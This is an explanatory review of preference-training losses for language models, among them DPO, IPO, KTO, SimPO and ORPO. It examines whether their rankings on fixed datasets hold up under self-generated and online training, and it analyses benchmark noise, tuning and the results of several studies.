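# Do rankings of offline preference methods transfer to iterative and online alignment pipelines?

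## Which methods are ranked, and what changes when a model trains on its own outputs?

Preference training adjusts a language model towards the responses that people, or AI models acting as judges, prefer. It usually follows supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example responses and produces the SFT model. The training data consists of preference pairs, each containing two responses to the same prompt, one marked better (chosen) and one worse (rejected). These comparisons are often easier to collect than well-written example responses.

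A preference loss trains the model directly on preference data, with no separate reinforcement learning step. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), from 2023, which was followed by IPO, KTO, SimPO, ORPO and many others. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) observes that each variant is reported to outperform DPO, but with such different base models, datasets and evaluations that the claims are hard to compare. Most of the rankings come from one pass over a dataset whose responses existed before training began. Leading laboratories mostly train on responses the model has just written, scored by a reward model or an automatic checker, and they often repeat this cycle many times. The loss that performs best in the first setting may not perform best in the second.

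### From rewards to a preference loss

Most of these methods start from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of paired contests. It gives each response y a hidden score r(y), the reward, and assumes that only the difference between two scores matters. With y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

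Equal scores give even odds, and a lead of 2 gives the better response about an 88% chance.

In classical reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model to the preference pairs. They then train the policy, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses, to earn high rewards. A reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it has learned from, so the goal includes a penalty for wandering off:

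maximise E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π(y) is the probability that the policy gives to response y, and π₀(y) is the probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. Beta (β) sets the strength of the pull back towards the reference. A larger β always means a stronger pull in what follows, though some papers use β for the inverse.

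Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. The goal above has a known exact solution:

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities, multiplies up those of high-reward responses, and divides by Z so that everything sums to one. Z is a sum over every possible response, which makes it far too expensive to compute. But the equation can be solved for the reward instead:

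r(y) = β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β · log Z

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. That leaves the probability of a recorded preference in terms of two language models and nothing else. Write h(y) for log(π(y)/π₀(y)), the amount by which training has made y more likely. Maximum likelihood then gives the DPO loss:

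−log σ(β · (h(y⁺) − h(y⁻)))

Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with the largest updates for pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order.

This derivation doesn't specify where the two responses come from. Rafailov and colleagues describe a recipe in which the reference model generates both responses and people label them, but they expected users to rely on existing public datasets in practice. When the model that generated a dataset was unavailable, they first fine-tuned the reference model on the chosen responses to reduce the mismatch between it and the data.

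### The rival losses

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) raised the main theoretical objection to DPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. If annotators always prefer one response to another, the Bradley-Terry model can express this only with an infinite reward gap, so DPO's optimum gives the rejected response zero probability however large beta is. Real datasets often have only one label per pair, which always looks like a unanimous preference. Their alternative, IPO (Identity Preference Optimization), moves the gap h(y⁺) − h(y⁻) towards a finite target of 1/(2β). In their example with two responses and a uniform reference, IPO gives the preferred response about 62% of the probability at a beta of 1 and 99% at 0.1, while DPO gives it 100% at both. Their experiments used toy problems with three or four possible answers, so they demonstrate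 the mechanism but provide little evidence about language models.

KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) needs only single responses marked good or bad, not pairs. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared h(y) for each response with a baseline z, the policy's overall KL divergence from the reference. The curve they applied to the difference flattens at both ends, so examples that are very easy or very hard for the policy hardly affect training. Strictly, computing z requires fresh samples from the policy, but sampling is slow, so they estimated z by matching prompts with responses to other prompts in the same batch.

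The other two losses drop the reference model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, pointed out that text generation does not use a reference model, so a reward defined relative to one may not match what the trained model produces. After DPO training, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of their training pairs. SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) therefore uses that average as the reward and trains the model to score the chosen response above the rejected one by a margin γ. ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) merges preference training into supervised fine-tuning. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, found that fine-tuning a small model on chosen responses alone made the rejected ones more likely too, so they added a penalty to the ordinary fine-tuning loss.

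In the table, a(y) is the average log-probability per token of a response, and odds(y) is p/(1 − p) with p = e^(a(y)).

| Loss | Formula for one training example | Reference model | Length normalisation | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(β(h(y⁺) − h(y⁻))) | Yes | No | Pairs |
| IPO | (h(y⁺) − h(y⁻) − 1/(2β))² | Yes | No | Pairs |
| KTO | Good response: 1 − σ(β(h(y) − z)); bad response: 1 − σ(β(z − h(y))) | Yes | No | Single responses |
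| SimPO | −log σ(s(a(y⁺) − a(y⁻)) − γ) | No | Yes | Pairs |
| ORPO | −a(y⁺) − λ log σ(log odds(y⁺) − log odds(y⁻)) | No | Yes | Pairs |

The KTO row leaves out the separate weights for good and bad responses, which are both 1 by default. Meng and colleagues write beta for the factor s in SimPO, but SimPO has no reference model to pull the trained model towards, so s only scales the reward. Their recommended values of 2.0 to 2.5 are therefore not comparable with the 0.1 that Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest for KTO.

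Some of these losses are more similar than their names suggest. Zhao and colleagues showed that ORPO's penalty behaves roughly like a length-normalised DPO without a reference model, with a beta that varies across examples. Length normalisation is also the central idea of SimPO, which came out later. A ranking of named losses therefore largely compares different combinations of the same few components.

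### PPO and GRPO

The older alternative is the policy-gradient method, a form of reinforcement learning that raises the probability of sampled responses in proportion to their reward. The standard one is PPO, which Schulman and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). The policy writes responses, a reward model scores them, and another network, the value function, predicts the expected score. The advantage is the actual score minus the predicted one. PPO multiplies the advantage by the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, and clips the ratio to a narrow band around 1, which removes the incentive to change the policy drastically based on one batch. GRPO, from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), omits the value function, which is typically as large as the policy. Instead, it samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each reward with the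 group's average. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO users often draw far more samples per prompt than PPO users, because a response's advantage depends entirely on how its reward compares with the rest of the group.

### A ladder from fixed data to online training

Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, divide the field in two. Offline methods learn from data that already exists, and online methods collect new examples during training. They call an online method on-policy when the model that writes the examples is also the model in training. The two-way division hides a good deal of middle ground, and much of the evidence on preference losses comes from there. Five steps cover it better:

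| Setting | Who writes the responses | Who usually labels them | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed data | Other models or people, before training | People or a strong AI model | Frozen |
| One pass over self-generated pairs | The starting model, once | A reward model | Frozen |
| Iterative rounds | The latest model, at the start of each round | A reward model or checker | Frozen, or replaced each round |
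| Semi-online | A copy of the model, renewed every few steps | A reward model or checker | Frozen or refreshed |
| Fully online | The current model, at every step | A reward model or checker | Frozen or refreshed |

Meng and colleagues give a clear example of the second step. They took prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and had an already instruction-tuned model write five responses to each. PairRM, a small model for ranking responses, scored the five, and the highest-scoring became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. They did this once and described the set-up as "closer to an on-policy setting". That description is fair, because the data match the policy on the first training step and become a little more out of date on every step after that. Iterative training removes this lag by generating new responses at each round, and semi-online training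 does so every few steps. Even PPO usually has a small lag because it makes several updates on each batch, and its clipped ratio is partly meant to cope with that.

Three things change along the ladder, and experiments often change more than one of them at a time.

One change is the source of the responses, which can change the ideal policy for a given loss. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses IPO's exact solution, which has the same form as the one above but replaces the reward with a win rate, the probability that y beats a response drawn from the source of the data. Changing that source therefore changes IPO's ideal policy, whereas DPO's stays the same if the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly and data are unlimited. Neither condition is realistic, but the contrast is a first reason to suspect that new data will affect some losses differently from others.

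The labeller changes too, because moving from the first step of the ladder to the second normally means replacing the original human or AI judgements with those of a reward model. Any improvement may then come as much from a better judge as from fresher responses. When Meng and colleagues replaced PairRM with a stronger reward model, their results improved significantly, even though the model being trained still wrote the responses.

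Refreshing the reference model between rounds also changes training. Suppose that each round reaches its exact optimum under the same reward, and that the trained policy then becomes the next round's reference. After k rounds the policy is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(k · r(y)/β), which is what a single round would give with β divided by k. The pull towards the original model therefore weakens with every round, even if the team never changes β. Chen and colleagues treat the refresh and the choice of sampler as separate settings. They prove that aggressive updates on mostly self-generated data can make IPO oscillate when preferences are circular (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), or collapse onto a few extreme responses when preferences are strongly ordered. DPO behaves similarly in their analysis. SimPO and ORPO have no reference to refresh, so the refresh can affect how they compare with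 other methods across rounds, even if nobody meant to test it.

### What it means for a ranking to transfer

Papers in this literature often rank methods by their scores on three benchmarks. In AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers to 805 questions against GPT-4 Turbo's own, and the length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. Arena-Hard is similar but uses 500 harder, mostly technical requests and compares the model's answers with those of an older GPT-4. GSM8K consists of grade-school math word problems whose final answers a program can check.

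When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, it scored 53.5% on GSM8K with KTO and 40.0% with DPO. Meng and colleagues used the same dataset and a very similar starting model, but measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and found 15.1% for DPO and 13.1% for KTO. Both results come from fixed data, so the order of two losses can depend on the benchmark even without a change in training setting.

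Rank transfer is the degree to which the order of methods in one training setting matches their order in another. To measure it cleanly, an experimenter has to hold the base model, the prompts and the benchmark constant. Here are invented win rates for two losses:

| | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Loss A | 25% | 40% |
| Loss B | 20% | 35% |

Online training raises each loss's score by 15 points. Loss A leads by 5 points both offline and online, so the ranking transfers, and a developer who picked A from the offline results would have picked correctly. If loss B instead reached 44% online, against A's 40%, online training would still help both losses, but the developer would have picked the wrong one. If B reached 39.5%, A would still rank first, but its half-point lead could easily disappear in a second run, and the choice of loss would no longer matter.

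A study can therefore compare the columns and establish that online training beats offline training without testing whether the ranking of methods transfers. Testing for transfer requires all four cells, because it means checking whether the gap between the rows is the same in both columns.

Comparisons of offline DPO with online PPO are common, but they fill only two of the table's four cells, and those two differ in both loss and setting. Suppose loss A is DPO and loss B is PPO. In the original table, online PPO beats offline DPO by 10 points, 35% to 25%, even though DPO is the better method in both settings. In the altered version, online PPO wins by 19 points, and PPO is the better method online. An experimenter who saw only those two cells would report a win for PPO in both cases and could not tell the cases apart.

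Ethayarajh and colleagues tested one of the missing cells, offline PPO. To make the comparison fair, they trained it on fixed data, with a reward of +1 for every chosen response and −1 for every rejected one. It performed as well as DPO on six of the seven models they tried, and fell behind only on the largest, Llama-30B. They conceded that the name PPO was "somewhat imprecise" for a method with no fresh sampling, and the rewards were very crude. Still, the near-tie suggests that some of PPO's reputation may be due to the data it usually trains on.

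The other empty cell is DPO on responses that the current model has just written. The table in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists DPO, IPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO under offline data and PPO and GRPO under online data. People have mostly used the methods this way, but the formulas do not require it. Winata and colleagues already list several methods under online DPO.

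## How reliable are rankings made on fixed datasets?

An offline ranking needs to replicate in a second offline experiment before it makes sense to test whether it holds online. If another team trains on the same data and gets a different order, there is no stable ranking to transfer, and a mismatch with online results is very weak evidence about transfer.

Take two losses whose true scores are 1 point apart, and suppose each measured score has a standard error of 0.8 points. That is about the error that Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) reported for 8-billion-parameter models on AlpacaEval 2 in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. The errors of the two scores combine, so the measured gap has a standard error of 0.8 × √2, or 1.13 points. The chance that the worse loss comes out ahead is

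Φ(−1/1.13) ≈ 19%

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two experiments disagree when exactly one of them gets the order wrong, which happens 2 × 0.19 × 0.81 ≈ 31% of the time. Now suppose that one experiment is offline and the other online, with the same true gap and the same noise in both. The ranking transfers perfectly, yet the two measured orders still conflict 31% of the time, and each conflict looks like a reversal.

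An error of 0.8 reflects the limited number of benchmark questions. Retraining the model with a different random seed, which changes details such as the order of the examples, adds more noise. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) gives a rare measurement of this noise. Three SimPO runs on Mistral-Instruct 7B that differed only in the seed had an average raw win rate of 33.8% on AlpacaEval 2, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, but the table uses it as a second noise level.

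| True gap | Wrong order, error 0.8 | Two runs disagree, error 0.8 | Wrong order, error 1.4 | Two runs disagree, error 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 19% | 31% | 31% | 43% |
| 2 points | 4% | 7% | 16% | 26% |
| 3 points | 0.4% | 0.8% | 6% | 12% |
| 5 points | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.6% | 1% |

These figures treat the errors as independent. But the models trained with the two losses answer the same benchmark questions, so comparing their scores cancels some of the noise from the choice of questions but none of the noise from retraining.

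### Eight losses under one protocol

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested eight losses in the same pipeline. They fine-tuned each base model on UltraChat, which has about 208,000 example conversations, and then trained it on about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs. For nearly every loss, they tried at least six values of beta with several learning rates and reported the best result. All their experiments took about 651 GPU-days.

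Four of the losses were DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO. The others were NCA, Cal-DPO, APO-Zero and ASFT, which are less widely used.

Gorbatovski and colleagues moved ORPO's fine-tuning into a separate first stage and kept only its preference penalty, unchanged, for the second. In a preliminary test on Llama 3.1 8B, this raised ORPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1%, moving it from well behind DPO (23.4%) to slightly ahead. Adding a tunable scale factor to the penalty gained another 3.5 points in the main experiment.

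The main results on the two Llama models were as follows. The two middle columns show length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Loss | Type | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B, Arena-Hard (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 11.4% | 26.8% | 19.0% (17.1–20.8) |
| IPO | Pairwise | 11.2% | 28.2% | 19.1% (17.5–20.6) |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 10.6% | 27.7% | 21.5% (19.6–23.4) |
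| ORPO | Pairwise | 10.7% | 28.3% | 20.9% (18.9–22.9) |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 10.4% | 23.2% | 17.3% (15.5–19.1) |
| NCA | Pointwise | 10.3% | 23.2% | 15.1% (13.6–16.7) |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 10.6% | 23.2% | 15.2% (13.7–16.8) |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 10.6% | 20.8% | 13.5% (11.9–15.0) |

On the 8B model, the four pairwise losses score within 1.5 points of each other on AlpacaEval 2, and each beats every pointwise loss by at least 3.6 points. That gap is large enough that considerable noise would not change which group ranks higher. The order within the pairwise group is less reliable, since DPO is last of the four at 8B and first at 3B.

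Even at 8B, ORPO's first place is fragile. The best of many runs is partly luck, so Gorbatovski and colleagues also averaged the three best configurations of each loss. ORPO then fell from first to last among the pairwise losses, with 25.7%, behind IPO (27.1%), SimPO (27.0%) and DPO (26.2%). SimPO also had fewer chances of a lucky run, because it had only one learning rate at this size. All four pairwise losses still averaged higher than the best pointwise loss, which averaged 22.8%.

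Earlier results replicate only in part. When Meng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on the same two datasets, SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 points and IPO trailed DPO by 3.8. SimPO's lead has now shrunk to 0.8 points, and IPO is 1.4 points ahead of DPO. The base models differ slightly, but heavier tuning probably explains part of the change. The best beta for DPO on the 8B model was 0.003, which keeps the trained model only very weakly tied to the reference model.

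Some disagreements between benchmarks are too large to be explained by noise. On Mistral 7B, IPO beat SimPO on AlpacaEval 2 by 24.5% to 23.1%, but SimPO won on Arena-Hard by 22.3% to 15.9%, and the Arena-Hard intervals do not overlap. A developer choosing between the two methods would pick a different one depending on the benchmark. An easy task may not separate the methods at all. When Gorbatovski and colleagues trained the 3B model to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4o judge 500 summaries, seven of the eight loss functions had win rates between 90% and 93%.

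### Why pairwise losses might do better

A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. A pointwise loss has separate terms that push the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down. Cal-DPO also has a pairwise term, but Gorbatovski and colleagues class it as pointwise. KTO also treats responses individually, but it was not among the eight losses.

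They used a permutation test to check whether the split between the groups could be a coincidence. There are 70 ways to divide eight losses into two groups of four, and they counted how many gave a gap between the group averages at least as large as the real one. On Llama 3.1 8B, no other division had a gap that large, which gives p = 1/70, or 0.014. The result was the same for all four measures: two win rates on AlpacaEval 2, the Arena-Hard win rate and the score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions that an AI judge grades. At 3B the results were mixed, with p-values from 0.014 to 0.443.

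The lowest p-value this test can produce is 0.014, which occurs whenever a loss group takes the top four places. A 5-point lead and a tiny one can therefore give the same p-value. At 3B, for instance, a gap of 1.4 points on Arena-Hard also gave 0.014. The four measures share the same eight trained models, so they are not separate confirmations. A strict correction for all eight tests would require a p-value below about 0.006, which is impossible with this design.

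The repeated experiments on other models are more persuasive. On Mistral 7B, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise loss on Arena-Hard and both AlpacaEval 2 win rates. On six mathematics benchmarks, which need no AI judge, the two groups' scores overlapped for Qwen 2.5 7B but not for Qwen 2.5 14B, where pairwise losses averaged 31.5% to 32.8% and pointwise losses 30.8% to 31.0%. Gorbatovski and colleagues also put the scoring formula of AlphaPO, another method related to DPO, into a pairwise and a pointwise loss whose formulas were otherwise identical. At 14B, the pairwise version scored 31.6% and the pointwise version 29.2%.

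But the order within the pairwise group changed again on mathematics. DPO came first at both sizes and SimPO last among the pairwise losses, whereas SimPO had beaten DPO on the 8B chat benchmarks.

Their proposed explanation starts from what they call prompt bias, the average score that a model gives to the responses to one prompt. Suppose that the chosen response has a score of 3 and the rejected one a score of 1. A pairwise loss registers only the gap of 2, so it is indifferent if both scores move up or down together. ASFT's preference term, a typical pointwise loss, is

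−log σ(r⁺) − log σ(−r⁻)

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. If both scores rise by a small amount, this loss changes at the rate σ(r⁺) + σ(r⁻) − 1. For scores of 3 and 1 the rate is 0.95 + 0.73 − 1 = 0.68, so lowering both scores together would reduce the loss, although the pair is already in the right order. Training pushes the rejected score down hard and the chosen score only slightly up, which lowers their average. This pressure on the average disappears when the scores are centred on zero, for example at 1 and −1. According to Gorbatovski and colleagues, removing this bias uses up capacity that the model could have spent on harder pairs.

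They tested the idea on a toy network with one to eight hidden units that learned to rank pairs of numbers. In the biased version, they added 0.9 to both numbers in a pair for half of the prompts. Without this bias, pairwise and pointwise losses did equally well. With it, pointwise losses removed more of the bias but ranked less accurately at intermediate sizes, most clearly with three hidden units. Above four units, the task became easy and the difference disappeared.

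This theory fits the main results if the Reddit task was easy and UltraFeedback was hard for the 3B model and moderately hard for the 8B model. But nobody measured difficulty independently. The setups are classed as easy or hard partly based on the results the theory is meant to explain, so it predicts little in advance about a new model or dataset. On the real models, the 8B results showed more prompt bias after pairwise training, as expected, while the 3B results were mixed.

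Gorbatovski and colleagues warn that their conclusions "do not automatically carry over to online or iterative preference optimization". Their analysis defines prompt bias as an average over the responses in a fixed dataset. In online training, the model keeps replacing those responses, so the average changes even when each response's score stays the same. Pointwise losses could be either more or less efficient online than on a fixed dataset, and these experiments do not show which.

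### Twenty variants of DPO

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared more losses on a narrower task. Li trained Qwen 2.5 Instruct models on GSM8K's training problems and tested them on its 1,319 test problems. The preference pairs came from the models' own attempts but stayed fixed during training.

Li trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with DPO and 19 alternative losses, using five seeds for each. Making 19 comparisons with DPO raises the chance of a false positive, so Li divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 19 to get 0.0026. No loss beat DPO by that standard. ORPO came closest, scoring 53.9% against DPO's 49.8%, with a p-value of 0.013. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, and it scored lower, at 38.2%.

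The data support a weaker claim than Li's conclusion that developers "can safely use vanilla DPO". The experiment could not confirm ORPO's 4-point lead, so it cannot show that the losses are equal. Li estimates that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference, but ORPO's result makes this hard to believe.

Li's framework never passed the seed to DistributedSampler, the PyTorch component that decides the order of the training examples, so runs with different seeds processed the same examples in the same order. Twelve of the 20 variants ended with exactly the same training loss for all five seeds. Yet every variant in the results table has some spread in accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with identical runs, and the p-values depend on that spread.

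After fixing the bug, Li retrained five methods at 1.5B with three seeds each. DPO averaged 49.1%, and its standard deviation fell from 2.3 points to 0.6. IPO averaged 52.2%, and its worst run beat DPO's best. Three runs per loss is a small sample, but the results suggest that IPO was better than DPO at these settings, which the larger experiment had not established.

The settings matter too, because Li did not tune any of the variants. Three trained abnormally, including SPPO, whose training loss climbed to 84 although the model still scored 52.6%. Li found a spread of nearly 16 points, mostly among losses that did worse than DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned every loss and found a stable difference between two groups. Neither study gives a good reason to expect a large gain from replacing DPO with another loss.

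### Does SimPO really go from last to first?

Li's most striking result comes from comparing model sizes. The table shows GSM8K accuracy, using the corrected averages for the 1.5B models. The two right-hand columns show the same 7B models scored in different ways.

| Method | 1.5B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 54.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
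| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

Under strict scoring, SimPO moves from last place at 1.5B parameters to first at 7B, and supervised fine-tuning moves from first to last. Li attributes this to model size. If that is right, rankings from small models don't carry over to large ones, even when all training is offline. There are several reasons to doubt Li's explanation.

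SimPO ranks first at 7B only under strict scoring, which requires answers in the prescribed form. Under flexible scoring, which accepts the final number in more forms, SimPO drops to fourth and DPO leads by 4 points. SimPO is then last among the four preference losses at both sizes. Li acknowledges that format contributes to the inversion and suggests that SimPO teaches the 7B model to format its answers well. Good formatting could be useful to a developer, but it is a different skill from solving the problems.

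SimPO's last place at 1.5B may come from a bad setting. Li gave every preference loss the same beta of 0.1. In SimPO, beta is the factor s, for which Meng and colleagues recommend 2.0 to 2.5. Li set the margin γ to 0.5. The loss reaches its midpoint when the average log-probabilities per token differ by γ/s, which is 5 at Li's settings, so the chosen response would need to be about 150 times as probable per token as the rejected one. In the four settings that Meng and colleagues used, γ/s was between 0.12 and 0.8, or 1.1 to 2.2 times as probable. At Li's settings, the loss therefore gives almost equal weight to every pair, including pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

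Gorbatovski and colleagues searched for the best value of s on mathematics with the same model family and chose 20, 200 times Li's value. Even with this tuning, SimPO had the lowest GSM8K score of their eight losses at 7B, 78.9% against 83.0% for DPO. This shows that model size alone doesn't put SimPO first, though it doesn't refute Li's 7B result, because they started from base models and used different training data.

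The training method also changed between the two sizes. Li trained all the weights of the 1.5B model but used LoRA at 7B, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. To separate the effect of size from that of training method, Li ran both methods at 3B and found almost no difference: SimPO scored 6.9% with each, and DPO scored 14.4% with full training and 16.0% with LoRA. However, the 3B base model scored 10.7% under strict scoring and 62.9% under flexible scoring, so the strict 3B results mostly measure formatting. Full training at 7B, which Li did not run, would be a much better test.

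The last problem is variation between seeds. Li corrected the sampler bug at 1.5B and 3B but not at 7B, so repeat runs at 7B are identical and each method effectively has one run. Two corrected DPO runs at 3B with different seeds scored 16.5% and 12.4%. SimPO's strict lead over DPO at 7B is only 2 points. With 1,319 test questions, each score has a standard error of about 1 point, not counting variation between training runs.

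SimPO's deficit at 1.5B remains after correction of the seeds, and the methods change order between Li's two model sizes. But size has not been shown to cause the change. Badly chosen loss settings could easily do more damage to a small model with all its weights trained than to a larger one trained with LoRA.

At 1.5B, all five methods performed about equally well on MATH, a set of competition problems harder than GSM8K, scoring between 26.5% and 27.0%. Li describes the order as inverting between the two benchmarks, with SimPO rising to second place on MATH. But SimPO's lead over DPO is 11 problems out of 5,000, which is well within the noise, so these scores don't show which method was best.

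### What else can change the order

Tuning a single loss can matter more than switching to another. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models using only DPO, varied beta and the learning rate, and rated the results by Elo, a scale based on head-to-head comparisons. On the 4B model, the best and worst settings were about 295 Elo points apart, which means the best has an 85% chance of beating the worst. The gain from DPO training itself was only 176 points, and the worst settings left the model below its SFT starting point. A paper with a poorly tuned DPO baseline could therefore make almost any alternative look good. Meng and colleagues suspected that earlier work had this problem, so they tuned every baseline.

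Good settings did not transfer reliably between model sizes or between preference datasets either, so a beta copied from another paper still needs tuning. Mahadik and colleagues also checked how well different benchmarks agreed on the ranking of settings. Chat benchmarks agreed moderately to strongly, with average rank correlations from 0.47 to 0.84 depending on model size. Benchmarks with fixed answers, such as GSM8K, hardly agreed, with averages between −0.10 and 0.27. Two AI judges gave almost the same chat rankings for models of 1.7B and above, but at 0.6B their correlation was −0.27. The smallest models may write answers too similar for a judge to tell apart, which makes them poorly suited to choosing a method. These results concern settings of one loss, but the same measurement problem arises when ranking different losses.

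Changing the training data can also reverse a large lead. In *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor* (2025), SimPO beat DPO by 29.0% to 20.5% in length-controlled win rate when Mistral-Instruct was trained on one dataset. When it was trained on several datasets, DPO led by 17.0% to 14.5%, though SimPO kept its lead in raw win rate. Noise alone is unlikely to explain gaps of 8.5 and 2.5 points in opposite directions.

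Adding a component to training can also change how losses rank. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) reports experiments on Pythia-2.8B in which a loss called DDRO had the highest average over four benchmarks, 29.6%. Adding a component called RC raised DPO and SimPO by about 2 points each but lowered DDRO to 28.3%, behind both of them. Based on the published standard errors, each average has a standard error of almost 0.6 points, so the exact order is uncertain, but RC clearly did not help all losses equally.

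The comparison between KTO and DPO is more consistent, provided that chat and mathematics are treated separately. On chat benchmarks, DPO usually wins. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) reports that KTO did not beat DPO on Llama 3 8B or Mistral 7B, in line with earlier results from Meng and colleagues, and in *RePO* (2025) DPO scored higher on ten of twelve measurements. On mathematics, KTO has often done better, as Ethayarajh and colleagues found on GSM8K. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that KTO beat DPO on all five mathematics benchmarks at both model sizes, by 1.3 to 10.4 points. Those scores are averaged over five seeds for generating answers but not over training seeds, so they don't show how much results vary between training runs. Li's results are mixed, with KTO 2 points ahead of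 DPO at 1.5B and almost 4 points behind at 7B.

Larger gaps can survive retraining. In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning whose answers describe sequences of one to six events, two SimPO runs on Qwen3.5-9B both scored 57.2%, while two KTO runs scored 47.8% and 50.3%. All four runs started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same preference data. But SimPO's lead came entirely from the longer sequences. On sequences of four events, the SimPO runs scored 57.0% and 55.0%, and the KTO runs scored 35.0% and 41.5%. KTO did slightly better on sequences of two and three events, and would have ranked ahead of SimPO if the test had stopped at three.

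## Does the order hold when the model writes the responses and a reward model labels them?

The smallest step away from fixed data is a single pass over responses that the starting model wrote and a reward model labeled. In the broadest comparison, SimPO stays first on chat benchmarks, and the order of five losses on AlpacaEval 2 hardly changes. But on Arena-Hard, ORPO overtakes DPO, and in one experiment that keeps the starting model the same, DPO rises from last to first.

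### Five losses in four settings

Meng and colleagues tested each loss in four settings, which form a natural experiment. In the two Base settings, they fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on UltraChat and then trained them on the existing UltraFeedback pairs. In the two Instruct settings, they started from the released instruction-tuned versions of Mistral and Llama and trained each on its own responses, which PairRM labelled. Each cell shows the percentage win rates on AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) and Arena-Hard, in that order.

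| Loss | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct | Llama Base | Llama Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5 / 16.6 | 32.1 / 21.0 | 22.0 / 23.4 | 44.7 / 33.8 |
| DPO | 15.1 / 10.4 | 26.8 / 16.3 | 18.2 / 15.9 | 40.3 / 32.6 |
| ORPO | 14.7 / 7.0 | 24.5 / 20.8 | 12.2 / 10.8 | 28.5 / 25.8 |
| KTO | 13.1 / 5.6 | 24.5 / 17.9 | 14.2 / 12.5 | 33.1 / 26.4 |
| IPO | 11.8 / 7.5 | 20.3 / 16.2 | 14.4 / 17.8 | 35.6 / 30.5 |

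Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. Five losses make ten pairs, so

τ = (C − D) / 10

where C is the number of pairs that keep their order and D the number that swap. A value of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means as many swaps as matches, and −1 means a complete reversal. KTO and ORPO tie on AlpacaEval 2 in the Mistral Instruct setting, so the values there include the standard correction for ties. The GSM8K row uses the mathematics scores that Meng and colleagues reported for the same models.

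| Benchmark | Base to Instruct, Mistral | Base to Instruct, Llama | Mistral to Llama, Base | Mistral to Llama, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.53 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

On AlpacaEval 2, the ranking changes more between model families than between Base and Instruct. From Mistral to Llama, ORPO drops from third or tied for third to last, while IPO rises from last to third. On Llama, the five losses rank in the same order for Base and Instruct. This is probably not luck, since two random orders of five losses would match only once in 120 times.

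The same Mistral models show different results on Arena-Hard. DPO beat ORPO by 3.4 points in the Base setting but lost to it by 4.5 in the Instruct setting, and the 95% intervals don't overlap in either. Those intervals don't include noise from retraining, but a developer who chose DPO over ORPO from the Base results would probably have chosen the worse method for the Instruct setting. Three other pairs of methods also swap order on Mistral, but those swaps are less certain because the intervals overlap in at least one setting.

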